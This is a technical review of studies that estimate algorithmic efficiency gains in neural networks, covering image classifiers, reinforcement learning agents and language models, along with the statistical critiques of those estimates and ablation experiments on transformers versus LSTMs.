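The compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold over seven years, halving about every 16 months. Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period. Progress was uneven. The same calculation would have given a halving time of 27 months in March 2017, when GoogLeNet still held the record, but 14 months by July, after MobileNet and ShuffleNet.

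Hernandez and Brown credit the gain to sparser connections, batch normalisation (rescaling the signals inside the network), shortcuts between layers, automated searches for good architectures, and networks of a more suitable size. They ran only a few ablations, so this explanation is mostly their judgement. They counted only the final training run, which leaves out the compute used to search for architectures.

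The learning rate schedule also had a large effect on the results. With the usual schedule, many of the newer networks reached the target at the 31st epoch, just after the learning rate had dropped tenfold. Lowering the rate smoothly instead often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, with little effect on final accuracy. AlexNet kept its original stepped schedule, so part of the gain for the other retrained networks may come from the schedule rather than the architecture.

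### Translation, Go and Dota 2

Hernandez and Brown also estimated gains on three other tasks, comparing an older system with a newer one each time.

| Task | Systems compared | Gain | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–French translation | Seq2Seq, Transformer | 61× | 3 years | 6 months |
| English–French translation, higher score | GNMT, larger Transformer | 9× | 1 year | 4 months |
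| Go | AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero | 8× | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2 (a team video game) | OpenAI Five, its retrained version | 5× | 2 months | 25 days |

The first row compares the Transformer with Seq2Seq, which took an estimated 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP to train. The Transformer's full run took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, and it matched Seq2Seq's score about a fifth of the way through. Dividing 4.0 × 10^19 by a fifth of 3.3 × 10^18 gives 61.

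An exponential curve can be drawn through any two points, so these two-point comparisons can't show whether progress was steady. They also depend heavily on how inefficient the first system was. The original OpenAI Five trained for ten months while the game's publisher changed the rules about every two weeks, but the retrained version only had to learn the final rules. OpenAI lists Seq2Seq as an ensemble, a group of networks that make predictions together, so some of the 61-fold gain may come from using one network instead of several.

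Over a short period, the doubling time is also sensitive to the dates used. According to OpenAI's post, the Dota 2 systems were three months apart, not two, which would lengthen the doubling time from 25 days to 39. Neither figure can sensibly be extrapolated, since doubling every 25 days would mean a 25,000-fold gain in a year. Hernandez and Brown warn that the Go and Dota 2 gains came mostly from single research groups over short periods, and so aren't comparable with a whole field's work on image recognition.

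They used the faster rates to argue that the ImageNet figure was probably too low for AI as a whole. The compute used in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied this by the 25-fold efficiency gain up to 2018 and estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. They call this estimate speculative, and it assumes that a gain measured on small image classifiers applies to the largest projects in other fields.

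### What an old, easy target rewards

The result is also sensitive to small changes in the target accuracy. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 epochs and needed another 28 to add the last 0.3 percentage points. If its designers had stopped training at 62 epochs, Hernandez and Brown would have reported a 30-fold gain instead of a 44-fold one.

Small networks have an advantage when the target accuracy is low. MobileNet and ShuffleNet, which held the record for least compute from 2017 to 2019, were designed for mobile devices. VGG-11 and Wide ResNet-50 needed more compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy, although VGG-11's final accuracy was much higher. ResNet-50, one of the most influential designs of the period, reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 2.2. Hernandez and Brown reduced it by a further factor of 2.1 by shrinking ResNet-50 to a size better suited to the target.

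Other biases make progress look too slow. Developers usually tune a network for its final accuracy, so only AlexNet was tuned to do well at AlexNet's level. The method also leaves out the gain from reaching a level of performance for the first time. AlexNet counts as 1 in the table, even though earlier methods might have needed an enormous amount of compute to match it. Hernandez and Brown think that new capabilities probably account for more algorithmic progress than later reductions in compute do. For example, they suggest that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing network, to the level of AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used.

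"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" repeats the comparison at ResNet-50's accuracy of 92.9% to check whether the result depends on the choice of target. A version of EfficientNet matched that accuracy with a tenth of the compute, which gives a doubling time of 17 months, close to the 16 months found for AlexNet's accuracy. This is weak support, because the estimate again rests on two endpoints and the numbers don't quite agree. OpenAI's list gives the compute as 17 teraflop/s-days for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for EfficientNet (one teraflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10^16 FLOP). The ratio is about 23 rather than 10, which would make the doubling time about a year.

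### One formula for 124 models

Erdil and Besiroglu did without a target in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. They collected published results for 124 ImageNet models, estimated the training compute of each, and fitted a single formula to all of them:

$$P = \sigma(C)\,\sigma(D), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

$P$ is the share of images for which the network's first guess is right. $C$ stands for effective compute and $D$ for effective data, both on logarithmic scales. With the fitted constants, they are

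$$C = 0.889 + 0.159\,t + 0.154 \ln c, \qquad D = 1.783 + 0.019\,t + 0.063 \ln d$$

where $t$ is the number of years since 2012, and $c$ and $d$ are the compute and the number of training images as multiples of AlexNet's. (The full model also includes random noise.) For AlexNet itself, $t$ and both logarithms are zero, so the formula gives 0.71 × 0.86, or 61%. Its real accuracy was about 63%.

The function $\sigma$ keeps each factor between 0 and 1, so a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy. When both factors are close to 1, the error rate is approximately the sum of a power law in compute and a power law in data. This resembles the Chinchilla formula, except that compute replaces model size and both terms shrink over time as methods improve.

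One year of better methods adds 0.159 to $C$ and doubling the compute adds 0.107, so the compute needed halves about every 8 months. Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on random resamples of their data and got an average of 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months. The interval includes 16 months, so the two studies don't contradict each other, as Epoch AI acknowledges in its summary.

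Erdil and Besiroglu also used their approach to show how much a threshold can matter:

| Target accuracy, first guess | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.7 |

Nearly all of the tenfold variation they describe comes from the last row. Between 60% and 84% accuracy, the halving time changes by less than a third. In the formula, $\sigma(D)$ is 0.86 for the methods of 2012 and the standard training set, so no amount of compute could take accuracy above 86%. Close to this ceiling, a small improvement in methods replaces a huge amount of compute, so the halving time falls sharply.

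The table also shows that the choice of target can't account for much of the difference between 9 and 16 months. They suggest that Hernandez and Brown found slower progress partly because AlexNet's accuracy is such an easy target, but their own estimate for 60% accuracy, which is slightly easier than AlexNet's level, is 7.7 months.

Their other explanation is that retrained copies of old networks benefit from modern software libraries, which hides some of the progress. But faster libraries save time, and Hernandez and Brown counted operations. Libraries could affect Erdil and Besiroglu's figures more, because they inferred the compute of some models from GPU hours, often assuming the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed. If better software shortened a training run, the model would appear to have used fewer operations. The two teams also studied different models. Erdil and Besiroglu left out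 networks designed by automated search, such as EfficientNet, the last record holder in the OpenAI series.

### Saving compute and saving data

In the formula, methods that get more out of each FLOP raise $C$ over time, and methods that get more out of each training image raise $D$. Because $C$ and $D$ combine nonlinearly, the share of an improvement credited to each change depends on the order of the changes. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore used Shapley values, a method from game theory. To explain the difference in accuracy between two networks, they switched the year, compute and data from the old values to the new in every possible order, and averaged the gain from each switch.

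| From | To | Better algorithms | More compute | More data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none |
| AlexNet | ViT-e, a large vision transformer | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Algorithms contributed more in the early years and compute more later. Epoch AI attributes roughly 45% of the overall progress to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data.

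They then divided the contribution of algorithms in the same way and attributed over three quarters of it to better use of compute. For the step from AlexNet to ResNet-50, better use of compute explained 60% of the improvement in accuracy, and better use of data explained 5%.

The evidence for this division is weaker than these percentages suggest. The yearly effect on data is 0.019, with an interval from -0.036 to 0.089, so the dataset contains too little information to distinguish no progress in data efficiency from quite fast progress. Erdil and Besiroglu had to add prior assumptions that kept the constants near zero, because without them about 5% of the resamples gave unrealistic values for the data terms.

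### How the two estimates have held up

Researchers and governments still use both figures. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites the 44-fold fall and the 16-month doubling time. *GATE* uses the faster 9-month estimate as evidence that efficiency can grow by a factor of 2.5 a year (0.4 orders of magnitude), and cites the same rate for language models, estimated with a similar statistical approach. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the 9-month figure a sixth of the weight in an average of four estimates, the fastest of which is 13 times the slowest.

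The threshold method is still used to check more elaborate models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits a statistical model to benchmark scores, then looks directly for newer systems that match older ones with less compute.

Later work casts more doubt on the idea that one rate applies at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that efficiency gains in language models depend strongly on the developer's compute, and that they came in bursts, mostly from a few large changes. The networks that Hernandez and Brown compared needed between 6 × 10^15 and 4 × 10^17 FLOP to reach AlexNet's accuracy, which is tiny by current standards. The 16-month figure is therefore poor evidence about the largest models, even if it is right for small ones.

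### Fewer samples for game-playing agents

Some applications are limited by data rather than compute. A robot that learns by trial and error, for example, may break things, and it can't practise faster than real time. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and learns from rewards, and each observed step is a sample. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, applied the fixed-target method to the number of samples an agent needs. Dorner used published training curves to find how many samples each algorithm took to reach a given score, then fitted an exponential to the lowest number achieved by each publication date.

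On 57 Atari video games, sample efficiency doubled every 10 to 18 months, depending on the target score. With DQN's 2015 score as the target, it doubled every 11 months. In simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk, the doubling time was 5 to 24 months for agents that received exact positions and speeds, and 4 to 9 months for agents that worked from images.

Developers were also using far more samples. The most ambitious Atari projects went from using 200 million frames per game in 2015 to 90 billion a few years later, a 450-fold increase. The best median score doubled about every 12 months when developers could use any number of frames, but every 23 months when they had only 200 million. Dorner concluded that roughly half of the progress in scores came from using more samples.

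The trends are too short and noisy to extend far. The image-based control tasks had existed only since 2018, and for one of the Atari targets the record changed just once in three years. On one walking task, the fitted curve implied that within six and a half years an agent would need only a single sample, which Dorner considers almost certainly impossible. Some of the progress reflects a change in priorities. Other researchers had made the existing Rainbow algorithm more than ten times as sample-efficient on a set of Atari games just by changing its settings, mainly so that it updated its network more often per frame.

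Updating an agent more often per frame takes more compute, so sample efficiency can rise while compute efficiency falls. The agent in *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) made eight updates per step, compared with one every four steps for DQN, and used a much larger network. It reached human-level scores on a set of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each, with at least 16 times fewer samples than DQN or Rainbow would need. Training took about six hours per game on one GPU. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) compared agents of this kind with one built for speed, and found that they needed fewer frames but more training time to reach a given score.

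## Language models: estimating algorithmic progress from 231 published results

Erdil and Besiroglu's approach to image classifiers also works for language models if enough of them have been scored on the same text. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected such scores and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Over nine years, a rate like that compounds to a gain of about 22,000-fold. Both figures depend on separating the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs, which is hard with published results because methods improved as training runs grew.

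The scores come from three benchmarks. Penn Treebank is an old collection of newspaper text, while WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 consist of Wikipedia articles and share a test set. The team gathered about 410 models, mostly from papers, and scored 25 of them themselves. The analysis needed each model's perplexity on the test text, publication date, number of parameters and training set size, which the team had for 231 models. In the main analysis they kept at most three models per paper, so that a few papers with many variants wouldn't dominate.

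### The augmented scaling law

Ho and colleagues started from the Chinchilla formula, in which the loss is a floor plus one term for model size $N$ and one for training data $D$. They then assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra data, and that both grow exponentially with the calendar:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{g_N (Y - Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{g_D (Y - Y_0)}$$

$Y$ is the publication date in years, $Y_0$ is a reference year, and $g_N$ and $g_D$ are continuous growth rates. If $g_D$ is 0.69, a model published a year later gets as much out of a billion tokens as the older one got out of two billion. Putting the effective quantities into the Chinchilla formula gives the augmented scaling law:

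$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}}\, e^{-a_Y (Y - Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}\, e^{-b_Y (Y - Y_0)}$$

The exponents $a$ and $b$ are the slopes for model size and data, as before. The new constants $a_Y = a\,g_N$ and $b_Y = b\,g_D$ measure how fast each term shrinks per year when $N$ and $D$ stay the same. The coefficients $A$ and $B$ have separate values for each benchmark, but all the models share slopes and yearly rates, whatever their architecture. The team set the floor $E$ to zero because their data were too noisy to estimate it.

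Compute is roughly $6ND$, so effective compute grows at the rate $g_N + g_D$, and the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{g_N + g_D} = \frac{\ln 2}{a_Y/a + b_Y/b}$$

years. In the conference version, Ho and colleagues estimated $a$ at 0.083, $a_Y$ at -0.001, $b$ at 0.030 and $b_Y$ at 0.038. That makes $g_N$ about -0.01 and $g_D$ about 1.27, for a halving time of 6.6 months. (The median over random resamples of the data was 6.1.) Taken literally, methods got no better at using parameters and about 3.5 times better at using data every year. But the division between the two is fragile. Anson Ho, the first author, later wrote in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain to parameters, while the total was a lot more stable.

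The fitted slopes are very shallow, giving a compute curve with a slope of only 0.022 when compute is divided optimally between model and data. At a fixed budget, better methods lower the loss by less than 3% a year, but with such a shallow slope this corresponds to a 3.5-fold yearly gain in efficiency. If the slope were 0.05, as in Kaplan's experiments, the same improvement in loss would correspond to a 1.7-fold gain, and the halving time would be 15 months.

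### Why the interval widened

When the paper first came out, Epoch AI announced a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time. The abstract of the conference version has a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. A lower confidence level should make an interval narrower, so something else must have widened it.

| Version | Basis of the estimate | Median (months) | 90% interval | 95% interval |
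|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | preferred formula | 8.4 | – | 4.5 to 14.3 |
| First | ten best fits, pooled | 7.8 | – | 1.5 to 17.6 |
| Conference | preferred formula | 6.1 | 3.3 to 11.3 | 2.4 to 14.8 |
| Conference | many formulas, pooled | 7.5 | 1.7 to 22.5 | 0.9 to 24.6 |

Mostly, the headline moved from one row to another. The announced 5 to 14 months came from a single preferred formula, and 2 to 22 months came from pooling the results of many. The team had tried 15 formulas, which differed in, for example, whether each benchmark had its own slopes. For the first version they pooled the ten combinations of formula and fitting penalty that best predicted held-out models. For the conference they pooled the best version of each formula instead, to better represent the disagreement between formulas. They also went through the data again and corrected errors, which moved the preferred estimate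 from 8.4 months to 6.1. (The main text of the conference version labels 1.7 to 22.5 a 95% interval, but the abstract and the appendices make clear that it is 90%.)

The wider interval is the better guide, since nobody knows which formula is right, but it still leaves out some uncertainty. The estimate also depends on how training data is counted, a choice that has nothing to do with algorithms. The main analysis defines $D$ as the size of the training set, no matter how many times a model went through it. When the team counted every token seen in training, including repeats, the median dropped to 3.0 months. When they also assumed a single pass for models whose number of passes they didn't know, the result was no longer statistically distinguishable from no progress. They had a good reason to prefer dataset size, because some papers report hundreds of passes and the later ones add little.

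They also tried the fixed-target method that Hernandez and Brown used for AlexNet. In the conference version, this gave a halving time of 11.7 months for matching the loss of Megatron-LM, a 2019 model, and 16.6 months for matching that of ALiBi, a later model. Both halving times are longer than the headline estimate, though each is based on only a few models. In the first version of the paper, the halving times for three targets ranged from 5.9 to 14.9 months.

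### Where 22,000 comes from

At one halving every 7.5 months, the nine years from 2014 to 2023 contain 14.4 halvings, a factor of $2^{14.4}$, or about 22,000. The period starts in 2014 because that is the date of the earliest model with known compute, although Gundlach and colleagues and others quote the figure for 2012 to 2023. The first version of the paper also gave 22,000, but its median halving times of 8.4 and 7.8 months would give about 7,000 and 15,000.

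The total gain is far less certain than the rate because errors in the rate compound. The preferred formula's doubling time of 6.1 months would give a total gain of about 210,000-fold. The ends of the 90% interval would give 28-fold and about $10^{19}$-fold, and the larger is plainly impossible.

Ho and colleagues call the calculation naive. No pair of models in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain, as expected, since nobody in 2014 trained a language model with a huge amount of compute. They also warn that the benefits of many innovations depend on scale. A tokenizer that helps small models may do nothing for large ones, and recent methods may bring little benefit at 2014 levels of compute. So the figure doesn't mean that someone could now match a 2014-style model with 1/22,000 of the compute at every scale.

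### The Transformer, and the split between methods and scale

To estimate the Transformer's contribution, the team added a constant that multiplies the loss of every transformer in the sample. In the first version of the paper, the architecture lowered the loss by 4.6%, equivalent to using 7.2 times as much compute, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7 times. On a logarithmic scale, this is about a fifth of the 22,000-fold gain, or "nearly two years" of progress. The conference version reports a slightly larger gain of 9.6 times but still describes it as nearly two years of progress. Both estimates are for a compute budget of $10^{25}$ FLOP, well above that of almost every model in the data. The Transformer's contribution was notably larger under three of the alternative formulas.

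Epoch AI also estimated in its announcement that the switch from Kaplan's scaling advice to Chinchilla's was equivalent to 8 to 16 months of progress, based on a compute-equivalent gain of two to four. The conference version lowers the gain to between 1.25 (for a model the size of GPT-2) and 1.6 (for Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM). With required compute halving every 7.5 months, that is about two to five months of progress.

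For the overall split, Ho and colleagues compared the 22,000-fold gain with the growth in training compute, which they put at about a million-fold over the same nine years. Together these make effective compute grow 22 billion-fold, with compute contributing roughly 60% on a logarithmic scale. They also calculated Shapley values, as Erdil and Besiroglu had done for image classifiers, to divide up the improvement between pairs of models:

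| From | To | Larger model | More data | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 17% | 40% | 44% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | Transformer (2018) | 48% | 21% | 32% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 | 50% | 26% | 24% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-3 | 63% | 30% | 7% |
| Transformer (2018) | Gopher | 62% | 25% | 13% |

They attribute 60–95% of the gains to scale and 5–40% to algorithms, with the algorithms' share shrinking over time. One possible reason is that innovation slowed after the Transformer. To test this, they let the rate of progress change at the start of a chosen year, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. The estimated rate was always a little faster after the cutoff, and much faster only when the cutoff was 2017. They therefore think it more likely that algorithms kept improving but compute grew faster, although they acknowledge that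 the test would have missed a modest change of pace.

"Better methods" in this table also includes longer context and better training text, which the law can't separate from better algorithms. Models that can use more of the preceding text predict the next token better, and the team roughly estimates that the reduction in loss from growing context lengths was 10–60% as large as the reduction from all algorithmic progress.

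### Two explanations that fit the same data

The Shapley values and the halving time both depend on the fitted slopes, which are hard to estimate when newer models are also larger. In a hypothetical field, a single lab publishes one model a year, each with ten times the compute of the last, and the loss falls by 13% each time.

| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Effective compute, explanation A | Effective compute, explanation B |
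|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 10^20 | 4.00 | 10^20 | 10^20 |
| 2019 | 10^21 | 3.48 | 10^21 | 10^22 |
| 2020 | 10^22 | 3.03 | 10^22 | 10^24 |
| 2021 | 10^23 | 2.64 | 10^23 | 10^26 |

Under explanation A, the compute curve has a slope of 0.06 and methods never improved. Under explanation B, the slope is 0.03 and methods became ten times as efficient every year. Both reproduce every loss in the table exactly. A slope of 0.05 would work too, with efficiency growing 1.6-fold a year. What the data do determine is a product:

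$$\text{slope} \times (\text{growth of compute} + \text{growth of efficiency}) = \text{yearly fall in log loss}$$

Measured in powers of ten, this is 0.06 × (1 + 0) for A and 0.03 × (1 + 1) for B. Both equal 0.06, so more models on the same trend line wouldn't help distinguish A from B.

A model off the trend line would help distinguish explanations A and B. For a model trained with the methods of 2021 but only 10^22 FLOP, explanation A predicts a loss of 3.03, the same as in 2020, and explanation B predicts 2.83. The real sample has many models that are small for their date, so the two explanations are easier to tell apart than in the table. But their predictions differ by only 0.20 nats, and the scores contain errors of that size. According to Ho and colleagues, switching from whole words to fragments of words can cut perplexity by about 30%, or 0.36 nats, with no other change to the network.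 In one replication of GPT-3, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data lowered WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59, or 0.39 nats. If such changes became more common over time, they would look like algorithmic progress.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that scale and algorithms improved together and are hard to separate in their data. Their estimates of $a_Y$ and $b_Y$ are also negatively correlated across resamples. In the first version, neither estimate was statistically significant by itself, though the halving time calculated from both was.

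A related problem arises when the benefit of an innovation depends on scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post, describes a hypothetical field that switches from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then changes only the size of its models until 2025. If the transformer's advantage is ten times larger at 2025 budgets than at 2018 budgets, the post argues, the method of Ho and colleagues would record a further tenfold gain, about 39% a year, over seven years in which nobody improved an algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues, whose experiments try to account for the 22,000-fold gain, suggest that this happened to a large extent. Because the training compute of notable models grew about fourfold a year, a gain that depends on compute can easily be mistaken for one that depends on time.

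A regression could in principle detect this, because the sample includes transformers of different sizes from the same year, but the evidence is too weak. The preferred formula, which has fixed slopes, explained about 91% of the variation in held-out results. Formulas with other kinds of slopes, including ones that change over time, explained 88–91%.

### Whitfill's critique

The augmented law also implies that everyone who publishes in the same year has equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this is hard to believe, and that dropping the assumption can bias the result. To keep the algebra short, Whitfill ignores the floor and the model-size term and adds a quantity $\varepsilon$ for how far a lab's methods are ahead of the average for that year:

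$$\ln L = \ln B - b \ln D - b_Y (Y - Y_0) - b\,\varepsilon$$

A regression has to leave out $\varepsilon$ because nobody can observe it. This biases the estimates if $\varepsilon$ is related to the size of the dataset, and it may be, because labs probably choose how much data and compute to use with some idea of how good their methods are.

The bias can go in either direction. If the labs with the best methods also use the most data, perhaps because good engineers are good at both, the regression attributes some of the benefit of their methods to data. The estimate of $b$ is then too high and the estimated rate of progress, $b_Y/b$, is too low. But labs with much better methods may use less data, because they can beat their rivals without needing a larger dataset. In that case the estimate of $b$ is too low and the estimated rate of progress is too high.

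Whitfill simulated this with the real dates and dataset sizes from the sample and a true rate of 0.45 a year. The regression gave a rate of 0.165 when the correlation between $\varepsilon$ and log dataset size was 0.5, and 0.93 when it was -0.5. The size of the error depends on how much labs differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

Whitfill looked for a hint about the direction of the bias in the real data by turning to experiments, where researchers hold the methods fixed, so selection can't occur. The corrected Chinchilla fit has a data exponent of about 0.37, while the first version of Ho and colleagues' paper has 0.04. Since the rate of progress is $b_Y/b$, where $b$ is the data exponent, Whitfill's "first-pass estimate" is that Ho and colleagues overstated the rate by a factor of about nine.

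This factor of nine divides the growth rate, so the halving time rises from 7.5 months to more than five years, and the total gain over nine years shrinks from 22,000-fold to about threefold. Gundlach and colleagues describe the critique as possibly reducing estimated progress by about an order of magnitude, which a reader could take to mean a total gain of 2,200-fold.

There are good reasons to doubt a correction that large, and Whitfill warns that the two exponents could differ for many reasons besides selection. One is that the Chinchilla fit includes a floor, while the formula behind the 0.04 does not. Kaplan's experiments also held methods fixed, and fitting their results without a floor gave a data exponent of 0.095. Ho and colleagues got similar slopes when they refit their law with a floor, but they estimated the floor for WikiText-103 at zero, so their data evidently weren't enough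 to locate it. They attribute the shallow slopes to the fact that about 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, a range in which the Kaplan and Chinchilla curves are hard to tell apart.

The factor of nine also fails a consistency check. Dividing by nine corrects $b$ but not $b_Y$, although Whitfill's own algebra shows that selection biases both. As in the invented example, the slope times the combined growth of data and efficiency has to stay the same. In the first version of the paper, data efficiency grew at a rate of about 0.9 a year, and Whitfill's simulation results imply that dataset sizes in the sample grew at roughly 0.95, so the product is 0.04 × 1.85, or 0.074. If the true slope were 0.37, the combined growth would be only 0.2, and efficiency would have had to fall by about half every year. Selection bias therefore can't explain most of the gap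 between the two exponents. It could still explain part of it, and even a small error in such a shallow slope has a large effect on the halving time.

### Ho's reply

Ho responded in February 2026 in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He conceded that the assumption of equal methods is "clearly false" and called the critique "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He also reported that Whitfill had found a bug in the paper's code that barely affected the numbers. He now lists the paper's result as a factor of 3 a year, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 64.

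Ho still thinks that efficiency improves several-fold every year. His main argument is that several studies with different approaches all allow for rates that fast, which he doubts is a coincidence. But those studies also infer progress from models that labs chose to build, and Whitfill's objection applies to almost any estimate of that kind, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Ho's best guess is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. This is higher than the paper's estimate, but it also covers improvements made after pretraining, which the paper excluded.

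Neither Whitfill nor Ho offers a corrected estimate. Whitfill suggests either finding something that changed labs' compute without affecting the quality of their methods, such as an outside supply shock, or running experiments in which researchers assign both the methods and the compute. Ho agrees about experiments. In November 2025, he and Whitfill had argued in a newsletter, listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, that experiments are now the best way to get better evidence.

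## Language models: removing the innovations one at a time

In a paper published in November 2025 and later revised, Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the estimated 22,000-fold gain by training small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. On small models, everything they tested added up to less than a tenfold gain. To explain the rest, they argue that the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data became far more valuable as developers scaled up.

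### What single components are worth

The team built a small transformer to current standards, changed one component at a time and measured how much compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss. Normalisation and the choice of optimiser mattered most, though each changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Newer activation functions (the nonlinear step inside each layer) and newer ways of encoding word order brought small gains. The common learning rate schedules hardly differed.

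All the changes together, including the switch from an LSTM, made training 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. The gap was proportionally similar for the changes made after the Transformer's introduction. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), the paper's first version gave a product of 3.5 for their separate gains but a combined gain of 1.3.

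Components that depend on one another would produce this pattern. Suppose two components double efficiency when a model has both, but do nothing separately. Removing either one halves efficiency, so each appears to double it and the pair appears to quadruple it, when the pair only doubles it. Estimating total algorithmic progress by combining published ablations risks this double counting.

### Adding components at two sizes

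Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, added components to a plain GPT-2-style model rather than removing them. They tested models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and counted how many steps each variant took to match the loss that the plain model reached after 50,000 steps. A gain below 1 means the component made training less efficient.

| Component added | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
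|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last two plus Flash Attention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Here the combined gain was close to the product of the separate gains. Multiplying the three gains in the last row gives a predicted combined gain of 3.65 for the small model and 1.92 for the larger one.

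Sanderson and colleagues wanted to separate "compute-dependent" innovations, which help mainly at scale, from "compute-independent" ones, which help at any scale. They put the two variants of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens, in the first group because their results improved with size. Both variants make attention more efficient. They put the other components in the second group, but that classification is doubtful because the components' combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size.

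The results for the larger model also contradict one another. Sparse attention finished with a loss of 3.42 and the plain model with 3.54, so sparse attention must have matched the plain model before the end of the run. By the paper's definition, its gain should then be above 1, but the reported gain is 0.96. The runs also stopped far short of convergence, which takes about 600,000 steps for a full-size model of this kind. The experiment provides decent evidence that some changes that require little extra compute help small models, but little evidence of how gains change with scale.

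Sanderson and colleagues estimated the gain from the Transformer itself using translation results from 2017. The smaller of two Transformers used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to beat an older system that used 7.7 × 10^19, a 23-fold gain in compute efficiency. The larger one roughly matched an ensemble that used 52 times as much compute. They therefore put the gain at 20- to 50-fold and guessed that it grows with scale.

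### LSTMs fall further behind

Gundlach and colleagues tested that guess. They trained transformers (1.6 to 29 million parameters) and LSTMs (1.6 to 20.5 million) on the same web text and tuned the learning rate the same way for each family. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, they found that the compute curve had a slope of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers.

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extrapolating the curves to the compute budgets of 2017 gives a gain of about 77-fold, well above the seven- to tenfold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for the Transformer with their preferred formula.

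The team also trained a "Retro Transformer", with its activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning rate schedule reverted to older versions. Its slope was nearly the same as the modern transformer's. Replacing the Adam optimiser with a simpler one, stochastic gradient descent, didn't noticeably change the slope either. So five years of refinements shifted the curve a little to the left, while the move from LSTMs to transformers made it steeper. Droppo and Elibol had also found a steeper slope for transformers than for LSTMs in an earlier study of speech models. The Baidu experiments, which included no transformers, had found that architecture had almost no effect on the slope.

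### Why the gain grows with compute

Write the old method's reducible loss as $A C^{-b}$ and the new method's as $A' C^{-b'}$. If the old method uses compute $C$, the new one matches it with a smaller amount $C'$ such that

$$A C^{-b} = A' (C')^{-b'}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad C' = \left(\frac{A'}{A}\right)^{1/b'} C^{\,b/b'}$$

The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the two amounts:

$$f(C) = \frac{C}{C'} = \left(\frac{A}{A'}\right)^{1/b'} C^{\,1 - b/b'}$$

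When the slopes are equal, the exponent is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. Slopes of 0.067 and 0.093 give an exponent of 0.28, so the gain grows 1.9-fold for every tenfold increase in compute.

The table starts from the measured gain of 7.9 and follows the two slopes downward. One unit is the compute an LSTM needs to reach a reducible loss of 3.4.

| Reducible loss | LSTM compute | Transformer compute | Gain |
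|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 1 | 0.13 | 7.9 |
| 2.5 | 98 | 3.5 | 28 |
| 2.0 | 2,800 | 38 | 72 |
| 1.5 | 200,000 | 840 | 240 |
| 1.0 | 86 million | 66,000 | 1,300 |

The second row agrees with the measured 29, so the slopes describe the tested range well. The last three rows are extrapolations. The gain rises more than 160-fold across the table, even though both methods stay the same.

### How the total reaches 3,360

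To see how much of the 22,000-fold gain this could explain, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the typical budget of a notable model in 2023 (1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in the first version of the paper). They then added the other innovations and got a total gain of 3,360-fold over an LSTM.

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From an LSTM to a transformer with Kaplan's allocation | 352× | 72% |
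| From Kaplan's allocation to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and the smaller changes | about 2.6× | 12% |

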